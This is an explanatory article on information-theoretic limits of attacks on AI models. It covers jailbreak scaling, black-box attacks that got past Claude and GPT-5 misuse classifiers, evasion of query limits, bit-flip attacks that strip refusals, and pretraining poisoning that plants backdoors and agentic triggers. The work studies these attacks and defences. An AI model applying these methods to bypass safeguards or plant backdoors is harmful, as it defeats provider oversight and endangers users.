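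If a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of working (p) and the attacker wants a 90% chance of success (s), the replies must supply 17.5 bits, which takes at least 18 yes-or-no replies. Random guessing would take about 2.3 million tries. Information theory allows any number of tries between these two, and the number a real attack needs depends on how well the replies guide the search.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

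In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker makes N random variations of a refused request and samples a reply to each, hoping that one succeeds. If every request were equally hard, the share still unbroken after N tries would be (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds. This share falls exponentially with N. In practice, some requests are harder than others and take many more tries to break.

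In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) define P as the probability that one sampled reply to a given request is safe. An attacker who samples k replies fails if all k are safe, and the share of requests where this happens is the average of P^k. If P is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share is 1/(k + 1), or about one in 1,000 after 1,000 samples. If P is spread evenly between 0 and 0.99, so that every reply has at least a 1% chance of being unsafe, the share after 1,000 samples is about four in 100 million. The share falls as a power of k in the first case, but the decline becomes exponential in the second.

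Halder and colleagues found the slower, power-law decline when they added no attack text. Optimised attack text made the decline exponential on weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B, but a stronger GPT model still followed the power law under attack.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both curves. In Biroli's model, borrowed from the physics of glass, each attempt has to cross a barrier, and the chance that it succeeds is

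p = e^(−α − η/T)

where α is fixed for each request, η varies randomly from one variation of the request to the next, and T here is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The effective barrier of a request is the negative logarithm of its average success rate, which is the selection cost in different units. The table gives these barriers in bits for five open models.

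| Model | Average selection cost | Standard deviation across requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before safety training | 1.0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.0 bits | 2.7 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 4.4 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 4.4 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.3 bits | 2.5 bits |

A hundred attempts supply 6.6 bits, just above the average number needed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they should succeed on somewhat more than half of the requests. Ten thousand attempts supply 13.3 bits and should succeed on nearly all of them. The averages can't be compared fairly across models, because Biroli chose the strength of the random changes separately for each one. They also depend on the automated judge. In a human check on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, only 14% of the replies that the main judge had flagged were harmful, which would add nearly 3 bits to that model's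 average.

If selection costs follow a bell curve, failures never settle into a fixed power law, because the exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts, N. In Biroli's data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli fitted the bell-curve model to at most 100 variations of each request and predicted the results for up to 10,000 on two Qwen models. The predicted share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for an earlier power-law method.

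Biroli attributes the exponential decline to short test sets. Once attempts have broken nearly every request on a list of 400, the hardest one dominates the average, and its failure rate falls exponentially. This happened in Biroli's experiments, but those used random changes, and Biroli's model doesn't cover attacks that optimise their text step by step, like those of Halder and colleagues. The average over any finite list eventually falls exponentially, so only tests with many more requests could tell the two explanations apart.

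*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* plots success against the attacker's computing power for four kinds of attack and fits a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Attacks that rewrite prompts used that power more efficiently than attacks that optimise tokens.

### What hiding the probabilities achieves

Some models choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues at the security company Enkrypt AI (2026) attacked seven of these decision models on tasks such as routing complaints and checking whether a leaked password is real. They tried to force each wrong answer in turn and could only add text to the end of one field. Fixed texts succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts, depending on the model. A search guided by the returned probabilities succeeded in 32% to 99%, with a median of 17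 to 72 queries per success, at a cost of two cents or less.

With two possible answers, the answer alone carries at most 1 bit. A probability rounded to two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits. More importantly for a search, the probability can show the attacker that a change helped before the answer flips. The attacker mostly lacked this guidance when the wanted answer started at a probability below 0.01 and another stood at 0.99 or more. In those cases, success fell from 62% to 26% on one model and from 60% to 11% on another, but hardly changed on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna (89% and 88%). The models were also most certain about these decisions, which may have made them harder to change anyway. Birur and colleagues did not run the same search without probabilities.

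An attacker can partly reconstruct a hidden probability by asking the same question repeatedly. When Birur and colleagues attacked gpt-6-luna through an ordinary chat interface that returned no probabilities, they sampled nine answers each time and counted them. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases, compared with 88% through an interface that gave probabilities, but each success cost about seven times as much. The interfaces also differed in other ways, such as their prompts. A more precise estimate requires many more samples, some 2,500 to estimate a probability near one half to within about 0.01.

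One bit per query can be enough even against strong defences. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that screen for biological misuse, learning only whether the system flagged each query. They needed 660,000 queries and $330 to get past the classifiers guarding Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 800,000 queries and $210 for the one guarding GPT-5. They used a separate, human-written jailbreak against the models' own refusals. In an earlier public challenge, people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Anthropic's classifiers and found one jailbreak that worked on all the test questions.

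If the search's 660,000 queries had been random guesses, they would have supplied 19.3 bits of selection. The search probably achieved much more, because it progressed far faster than random sampling on a simpler classifier.

### Query limits and attacks found elsewhere

MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), a summary of Kaneko and Baldwin's paper, suggests treating N × I as a budget, where an attacker who may send N queries an hour, each leaking I bits, can make at most N × I bits of progress an hour. This is a sound limit on what an attacker can learn from replies, provided that I is the most any query can reveal. But it offers little protection at realistic rates. A hundred yes-or-no replies can carry 100 bits, far more than the 17.5 bits in the one-in-a-million example, so a limit of 100 queries helps only as long as attackers make poor use of the replies.

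Current attacks on well-defended systems use queries inefficiently, so query limits and account bans still matter. Davies and colleagues worked from accounts exempt from bans and triggered many flags. If half of their 660,000 queries had been flagged and the provider had closed each account after 100 flags, the search would have used up 3,300 accounts. They recommend monitoring queries in batches as well as one at a time. The attacks on decision models are much harder to catch this way because, as Birur and colleagues point out, sixty queries spread over a day can pass for ordinary traffic.

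A query limit also covers only queries to the provider's own system. An attacker with a similar model, or a copy of the same one, can search on it without that limit and then use the finished text on the target. In the bound above, this raises p, the chance of success before the first query. The triggers that Wallace and colleagues found with one model's weights also worked on other models. Texts that Birur and colleagues had fitted to one interface of gpt-6-luna worked on 28% of first tries through the other interface. A 28% chance corresponds to only 1.8 bits of selection. If an attacker had ten such texts and each worked independently, at least one would succeed 96% of the time.

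Attacks can also carry over from one request to another. *FlipJev* (2026) reports universal suffixes for decision models, found without access to the models' internals. Davies and colleagues optimised their text on a single question, and it also worked on questions not used in the search. An attacker therefore needs to make the 660,000 queries only once. A provider can ban the accounts that ran the search, but anyone who obtains the text can use it from a new account on the first try, until the provider changes the classifier.

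## How few bits are enough in the weights or the training data?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to add something to each input or, in Fort's experiments, to the activations. An attacker can also change the model by altering its stored weights or adding documents to its training data. The change affects every later use of the model, even when the attacker adds nothing to the input.

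### Thirteen flips among 93 million bits

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, so the smallest possible change to a model is one flipped bit. Attackers can sometimes cause such flips with Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. They need to run a program on the same machine, but they don't need permission to write to the victim's memory.

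Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, simulated bit flips in image classifiers that store each weight as an 8-bit whole number. ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, stores its weights in 93,516,096 bits. Flipping 13 of them cut its accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits and needed only 11 flips.

The attacker flips only 13 bits but must supply far more than 13 bits of information to specify which ones. Specifying 13 positions in order takes 13 × log2 93,516,096, or 344.2 bits. The order doesn't matter, which reduces this by log2 13!, or 32.5 bits. The control budget is therefore about 312 bits, or 24 for each bit flipped.

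Specifying which bits to flip takes at most 312 bits of information, but nobody knows how much less would be enough. Sets of flips that work are clearly uncommon, since 100 random flips lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point. Rakin and colleagues found a working set by using the network's gradients, so their attacker must be able to read the weights.

The number of bits an attacker needs depends heavily on how the model stores its weights. Many models use floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a fraction and an exponent, and flipping the highest bit of the exponent can make a small weight enormous. In a 32-bit floating-point version of ResNet-18, one such flip in a randomly chosen weight was enough to ruin the network. If this works for nearly every weight, about one in 32 single-bit flips succeeds, so an attacker could find one by luck. Selecting such a flip takes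 about 5 bits of information, compared with the 28.5 needed to specify one particular bit in the network.

### Flips that remove a model's refusals

Ruining a network is easier than changing one behaviour and leaving the rest intact. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) looked for bit flips that would stop a language model from refusing harmful requests without making it noticeably worse at other tasks. They tested ten open models on 159 such requests. Flipping 5 to 25 bits raised the share of harmful replies from an average of 9% to between 80% and 98%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary benchmarks by an average of 2.3 points.

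The table shows four of these models. The fourth column gives the control budget of an attacker who may flip that many bits anywhere in the model, assuming each parameter is stored in 16 bits.

| Model | Bits in the weights | Bits flipped | Bits needed to choose them | Harmful replies, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24 billion | 25 | 780 | 9% to 81% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 112 billion | 5 | 180 | 12% to 94% |
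| Llama2-7B | 112 billion | 25 | 830 | 1% to 87% |
| Llama3-70B | 1.12 trillion | 18 | 670 | 8% to 98% |

Larger models didn't need more flips. Specifying each flip takes more bits in a larger model, but ten times as many parameters add only 3.3 bits per flip. The number of changes is also a poor guide to their effect. An older method that edits between 0.7 and 23.4 billion parameters succeeded 80% of the time on average, compared with 90% for these few flips. Flipping one exponent bit can change a weight from about −0.11 to −7,168.

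These results assume that the attacker can flip any bit. In a test on a real GPU, an NVIDIA A6000, Coalson and colleagues had only two usable memory cells, yet five models gave harmful replies to 69% to 91% of the requests. The attacker knew the model's weights and ran a program on the same GPU, taking turns with the user running the model, and error-correcting memory was switched off. An attacker who knows only a close relative of the model may also be able to choose effective flips. Flips chosen for an earlier training stage of Tulu3-8B produced harmful replies 70% of the time on the finished model, compared with 87% for flips chosen for the finished model. Between less closely related models, the rate fell below 20%.

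A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that flipping a single bit can create one in an image classifier with floating-point weights, where earlier methods needed tens or hundreds of flips. Across four image datasets, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen class 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell by 0.06%. In a network the size of ResNet-18, specifying which bit to flip takes at most 28.5 bits of information. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the result to models that store their weights as whole numbers.

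It is less clear how often such attacks would work outside a laboratory. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that published results often come from one favourable outcome on one device, and that stray flips elsewhere can wreck the model. But the hardware obstacles are shrinking. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in an NVIDIA GPU's memory, using only the access of an ordinary user who shares the GPU. One flip cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to SecurityWeek, and NVIDIA referred customers to error-correcting memory. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks and concludes that error correction is not a secure defence.

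### 250 documents

An attacker who can't reach the weights may still influence them through the training data, since language models learn from web text that anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of this text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents might be enough instead.

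The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, or half or twice that for some of the smaller models. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Every poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the same trigger, then random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

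The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

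Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the pretraining experiments stopped before the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, gave them clean assistant training, and checked whether the resulting agents would issue an attacker's command on a computer. This attack took far more documents. With a rare string as the trigger, 2,500 documents made the largest model issue the command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts. About 500,000 documents (0.1% of the training data) raised this to 20% in a comparable run. With an ordinary file path as the trigger, the figure was 92.7% for the same share of poisoned documents.

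In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) tried to plant a hidden action that starts once the system date reaches a certain year. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is not always constant across dataset sizes. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference whose strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that general damage to a model's language ability also depends on the share, roughly as a power law. Backdoors don't always last, either. Hu's survived clean training, but in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*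 (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage.

### Why counting documents doesn't count information

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. At 16 bits a token, an attacker who can write anything in them controls about 6.7 million bits. This attack uses hardly any of them, because most of the text is random filler and different random filler would work as well.

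Suppose the attacker picks a trigger of three tokens at random, which takes 48 bits, and always wants the model to produce the same gibberish. The mutual information between the choice of trigger and the documents can't exceed 48 bits, whether there are 250 documents or a million. A reader who already knows the trigger learns nothing new about the attacker's choice from another document that contains it.

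The repetition is necessary because training adjusts the weights only slightly after each batch of text, so one document has little effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data. Consistent with this, the attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many into the same batch, which leaves fewer separate adjustments. The figure of 250 therefore measures how much repetition this training process needs for this behaviour, and it can't be converted into a minimum number of bits.

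Poisoned documents can also carry more than one message. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a single model learned five backdoors at once, each linking a different name to a different language.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues also found that poisoned examples can have no effect until someone adds clean ones. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such data. A second copy, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone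 else in English.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, led to German answers at most 4% of the time.

The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training on these and correctly labelled images of other digits, the classifier classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

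The proposed explanation is that poisoned examples alone don't show what causes the unwanted trait. Michael's name and the number task always appear together, and the model tends to link the trait to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, so the model links the trait to the name instead. In a simple regression model of this process, the fraction of the trait that the trigger brings out is

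L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, but using 100,000 poisoned examples alone leaves it at 3%.

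The formula fits these results well, but it implies that poison alone can never have much effect, which is not always true. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. All the language experiments used small models and fine-tuning, so the effect may differ in pretraining.

Influence therefore doesn't add up example by example. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to plant the 5,000 lists, and an observer then reads one of the model's answers to Michael. Without the clean lists in the training data, the model answers in English either way, so the answer carries no information about the toss. With the clean lists, a German answer proves that the attacker planted the 5,000 lists, and an answer carries 0.51 bits on average, even though the attacker's examples are the same in both cases. A defender who tests a suspicious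 batch of data on its own could measure zero influence and still end up with a backdoor after mixing the batch with clean data.

### Attacks that leave the prompt alone

The counting bound in the first section assumes that only the attacker's input can vary, so it covers an attacker who has changed the model only if the count includes those changes. After the bit flips in *PrisonBreak*, the model complies with a plainly worded harmful request. The trigger in *SilentCall* is a date that the system supplies, and the file path used by Hu and colleagues can come from the user's request. In these cases the attacker's control budget in the prompt can be zero, so a limit on untrusted text would not stop the attack.

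A bound on attackers who can alter the weights or training data has to add up their bit budgets for the weights, the training data and the prompt, because they can supply most of the required bits long before anyone uses the model. Suppose an attacker could train a model to give 1,024 1,000-token replies, each with its own trigger. Specifying all the replies might take 16 million bits of training data, after which 10 bits in the prompt would be enough to pick one. A 10-bit limit on the prompt would still restrict the attacker to those 1,024 replies, but the attacker would have written all of them in advance.

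## Does compressing what a model sees make it robust?

A classifier needs very little of the information in a picture. Naming one of ten equally likely classes takes log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, while a CIFAR-10 image consists of 24,576 bits (3,072 entries of 8 bits each). An attacker may be able to use the bits the classifier doesn't need, so researchers have tried to make models robust by discarding most of them, either before the picture reaches the model or inside it.

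### Rate-distortion and the information bottleneck

Information theory describes how much a signal can shrink before it loses too much. A compressor replaces a signal X with an approximation X̂, and the distortion is a measure of the error. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest number of bits per sample that keeps the average distortion at or below D. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which R(D) is the smallest mutual information I(X;X̂) over all ways of producing X̂ that meet this limit. Only a few kinds of signal have an exact formula. If X follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and the distortion is the mean squared error, then for any D up to the variance

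R(D) = 0.5 × log2(variance/D).

With a variance of 1, an error of 1/4 takes one bit and an error of 1/16 takes two, so each extra bit cuts the error by a factor of four.

A classifier doesn't have to reconstruct the picture, so squared error is the wrong measure for it. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, counts only the loss of information about the correct label, Y. It looks for an internal summary Z of the input that maximises

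I(Z;Y) − β × I(Z;X).

The first term rewards information about the label, and β sets the penalty for each bit that the summary keeps about the input. If β were zero, the whole image would score as well as any summary.

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alemi, Fischer and colleagues expected that small, idiosyncratic changes to an input would have difficulty passing through such a bottleneck. According to *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022), Fischer later suggested that networks are vulnerable because they retain too much information about their training data.

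By the counting bound, a summary that lets a model name any of ten classes must be able to carry 3.3 bits, which is enough for an attacker to dictate the class. Making the summary too small for the attacker to do this would also leave the model unable to name all ten classes. Compression can therefore help only if it removes the parts of the input that an attacker can change and keeps the parts that they can't.

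### How many pictures an attacker can't confuse

The attacker's changes leave enough information in a picture that some classifier could still recover the label. A packing argument shows this by counting how many pictures fit in the space without getting too close to each other.

Suppose a sender chooses which pictures to use, and an attacker can then change each entry by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. If two values are at least 17 steps apart, the attacker cannot turn both into the same value. The values 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255 therefore give 16 distinguishable levels, or 4 bits, per entry. The 3,072 entries together carry 12,288 bits, which the receiver can recover by rounding each entry to the nearest level. This is half of what the picture could carry without the attack, and about 3,700 times what is needed to specify one of ten labels.

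An attacker who can repaint any 20 pixels destroys even less information. Error-correcting codes need two spare pixels for each one the attacker might corrupt, so 984 of the 1,024 pixels can still carry 23,616 bits of data. Yet such changes cut one robust model's accuracy to 3.1%, as described earlier.

Capacity therefore doesn't rule out robustness. But in this argument the sender can design the pictures, whereas photographs of cats and dogs may lie close together. A bound on the error of real classifiers has to account for the data.

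### The lowest error that the data allow

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) derived a limit on how accurate any classifier can be under attack in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε can turn both into the picture halfway between them. Any classifier must give that picture a single label, so it gets at most one of the two right.

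If n pictures of each class can form at most m such pairs, with each picture used only once, every classifier has an error rate of at least m/(2n) under attack. With 2,000 pictures of each class and 500 pairs, the minimum is 12.5%. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, the cost of moving a cat onto a horse is 0 if the attacker can merge the two pictures and 1 otherwise. Bhagoji and colleagues also proved that some classifier achieves the minimum, so the bound can't be improved for the same data.

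For 2,000 cat images and 2,000 horse images from CIFAR-10, the bound under the L-infinity limit stayed at zero until ε reached about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the usual 8/255. At 8/255, then, an attacker can't change any of the cat images and any of the horse images into the same image. The bound must reach 50% when ε is 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every image solid grey.

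A minimum of zero for 4,000 pictures doesn't prove that a robust classifier of cats and horses exists. The pictures are thinly scattered in 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier could achieve it by memorising them. A larger sample would contain closer pairs, so the minimum for all cats and horses is probably higher. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original label, which also suggests that the true minimum at 8/255 is above zero when all ten classes are included.

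### The same number of bits, but different robustness

Bhagoji and colleagues also solved a simple case exactly. Each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +μ in one class and −μ in the other. An attacker who can shift every feature by ε makes the features with μ below ε useless and reduces μ by ε for the rest, so a robust model should discard the features with μ below ε.

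Suppose one strong feature has μ = 2, 400 weak features each have μ = 0.1, and ε = 0.1. The theory then gives these error rates.

| What the classifier uses | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 features, weighted for the best clean accuracy | 0.2% | 9.0% |
| The strong feature only | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| The 400 weak features only | 2.3% | 50.0% |

The classifier that uses only the strong feature has the lowest possible error under this attack. Discarding information helps here, though it lowers clean accuracy somewhat. But the classifier in the last row also discards information, and under attack it does no better than chance. The information bottleneck doesn't favor the strong feature over the weak ones, because the best weighted sum of the weak features has exactly the same distribution in each class as the strong feature, so it provides the same information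 about the label for the same number of bits.

An even simpler example compares two one-bit summaries of a picture with 1,001 pixels, each black or white. One summary gives the colour of the centre pixel, and the other gives the majority colour. An attacker who may repaint any one pixel can always flip the first summary, but can flip the second only when the pixels are split 501 to 500, which happens in about 5% of random pictures. If 600 pixels are white, flipping the second summary takes 100 changes.

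Compression can make a summary more sensitive to small changes in the input. A cryptographic hash function, for example, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of those 256. A milder version of this may happen inside neural networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats a network layer as a rate-distortion problem, in which the number of neurons limits how much information can pass and the distortion is the loss in task performance. If the task requires more features than the layer has neurons, the most efficient encoding makes the features overlap. This overlap could help an attacker. If one feature overlaps by a tenth with each of 100 others, raising each of the others by one unit moves the first by ten units.

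A defender could penalise sensitivity directly instead of the number of bits. The survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes a method that adds a penalty on Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the summary's distribution changes when the input changes slightly.

### Bottleneck models under attack

Alemi and colleagues made the bottleneck practical for neural networks. Their encoder maps each input to a Gaussian distribution over possible summaries, and the classifier receives random samples from that distribution. The training loss includes a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence of this distribution from a fixed Gaussian. The average of this divergence is an upper bound on I(Z;X), the mutual information between summary and input, which is hard to compute directly.

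On ImageNet, the bottleneck was placed after the already trained layers of an existing network. The best version kept about 45 bits per image and classified 80.12% of images correctly. Without a penalty on retained information, the network kept more than 10,000 bits per image and classified 78.87% correctly. Discarding over 99% of that information therefore did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs.

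They then attacked 30 correctly classified images with Carlini and Wagner's L2 method, trying to make the model answer "soccer ball". The attack always succeeded on the original network. The bottleneck model misclassified all 30 images too, but it answered "soccer ball" for 17 and gave other wrong labels for the remaining 13. The changes to the images had to be about three times as large in L2 norm as for the original network, so the bottleneck gave some protection.

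An average of 45 bits was still too many, because choosing freely among 1,000 classes takes only 10. That average is also taken over ordinary photographs and is not the capacity of the bottleneck. An attacker picks unusual inputs, and the training objective does not limit how much information the encoder passes on about those.

Even the partial protection may have come from weak tests. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, suspected gradient obfuscation, where a model's gradient doesn't lead an attack to changes that would fool the model, even though such changes exist. One sign was that the bottleneck models scored above 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing, against a one-step attack of size 0.5 on handwritten digits. An attack that large can make every digit solid grey, so no classifier should do better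 than guessing.

The researchers then ran a 40-step attack of size 0.2 from many random starting points, and with enough restarts, accuracy on the digits fell to zero. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a standard 20-step attack was so unreliable that some undefended networks appeared more robust than an adversarially trained one. Stronger attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero. Results for the bottleneck models varied widely between training runs, and the best scored 15.8%, compared with 44.04% for the adversarially trained model from 2018 on RobustBench. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence, and their experiments didn't settle whether bottlenecks help at all.

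Korshunova and colleagues also built an artificial task that should have suited the method. Each example has two numbers. The first lies between −10 and 10, and its sign always gives the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign gives the label 90% of the time. The ideal summary is one bit, the sign of the first number, and an attacker who can shift each number by 1 could flip that bit in only 10% of cases. The trained bottleneck model also used the second number, so shifting that number alone caused many errors. They couldn't say whether the training method, the approximate objective or something else was responsible.

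Some later work has abandoned compression. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* describes a variant of the method that keeps all the information and tries to separate its sources instead.

### Compressing the picture before the model sees it

A defender can also compress the input without changing the model. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested five ways of altering an image before classification. One stores each colour value in 3 bits instead of 8, and another applies JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100. Both remove small variations, which should include the ones an attacker adds.

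By a rough calculation, rounding to 3 bits cuts the attacker's control budget for a CIFAR-10 image from 12,560 bits to about 1,340. This assumes that the 256 values fall into eight bands of 32 and that the image uses all values equally often. A shift of up to 8 steps can then push a value into a neighbouring band only if the value starts close to that band's edge, as about 44% of values do. Each of these values gives the attacker one bit, the choice between two bands, and the others give nothing. The remaining budget is still about 400 times what it takes to choose among ten classes. Rounding also enlarges the changes that remain, because a value that crosses into the next band moves by about 36 steps instead of at most 8.

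Rounding also hides the gradient, since a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded picture the same. This made such defences look stronger than they were. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the attack applies the compression when computing the model's answer but ignores it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough, because the compressed picture closely resembles the original. The attack cut the accuracy of the input-transformation defence on ImageNet to 0%, with a typical change of little more than one step out of 255 per entry.

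Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The adversarially trained model among the nine, which doesn't compress its input, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

Compression programs are now often neural networks, which attackers can also target. *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) cites earlier evidence that adversarial noise can greatly increase the size of the compressed file. The review *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) still lists compression as a way to remove adversarial noise, but notes that defences added to a model already in use protect less predictably than those built in during training.

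### A bottleneck for text

*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that classify text. It added a penalty on the information each word's internal representation keeps about the word. A second penalty ties the representation of the whole sentence to words that matter for the answer but are hard to exploit.

They also offered a theorem that limits how much information about the label Y an attack can remove. This loss is the difference between I(Y;T) and I(Y;T′), where T is the representation of the original text and T′ is that of the altered text. It is at most log C plus four sums that depend on how much information the word representations keep. C is the largest number of altered texts that the attacker can make from one original.

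If an attacker can choose among k versions of each of n words, the attacker's control budget, log C, can be as large as n × log k. No bottleneck reduces this budget. For 20 words with 8 versions each, it is 60 bits. One task in the experiments has three possible labels, so the text can contain at most 1.58 bits about the label. The bound is therefore useful only for an attacker with fewer than 1.58 bits, such as one who can choose between two versions of a single word.

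The four sums make the bound even looser, because they grow with the number of possible representations. Two of them also have negative coefficients, which the proof multiplies as if they were positive. Dropping those two sums removes this error but doesn't make the bound any more useful.

The experiments are less encouraging than they first seem. TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 0.0% on examples from SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. With both penalties, BERT scored 36.7% on the same altered examples. But TextFooler had selected swaps that fooled ordinary BERT, so almost any other model would do better on them. Ordinary RoBERTa, which has no bottleneck, scored 56.6%.

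A fairer test is ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool this kind of model. The bottleneck penalty alone raised BERT's accuracy on it from 26.5% to 27.7%, and both penalties together raised it to 29.2%, still below the 33% or so expected from guessing among the three labels.

### An information budget for code models

*The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* proposes a limit that seems to make capability and security compete for the same bits. It concerns a model that writes code from a prompt p, and an attacker who changes the prompt to p̃. Let c* be the correct solution, c the code that the model writes from the original prompt, and c̃ the code that it writes from the altered one. The paper defines two quantities:

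- Cap = I(c*;c), the information that the model's code gives about the correct solution
- Sec = I(c;c̃), the information that the two pieces of code share

and proves that

Cap + Sec ≤ H(c*) + I(p;p̃).

The right-hand side is the entropy of the correct solution plus the attacker's information budget. As described in the first section, this budget measures how much of the original prompt survives.

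The proof bounds each term separately. Cap can't exceed H(c*), because no variable can carry more information about the solution than the solution itself contains. The two pieces of code are linked only through the two prompts, so by the data-processing inequality, Sec can't exceed I(p;p̃). Adding the two bounds gives the result.

The second step assumes that, once both prompts are fixed, the model writes each piece of code independently. This holds for a model that starts afresh for every prompt, but not for an assistant with memory, which might reuse its earlier code even if the two prompts had nothing in common. The paper excludes such systems, as well as those with shared caches or retrieved documents.

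Because each term has its own ceiling, the inequality doesn't imply a trade-off. Suppose there are eight equally likely tasks, each with its own solution, and the attacker rewords the prompt so that it still identifies the task but keeps no other information from the original. H(c*) and I(p;p̃) are then both 3 bits. A perfect model writes the correct solution for both the original and the reworded prompt, so Cap and Sec are also 3 bits each, and both reach their ceilings.

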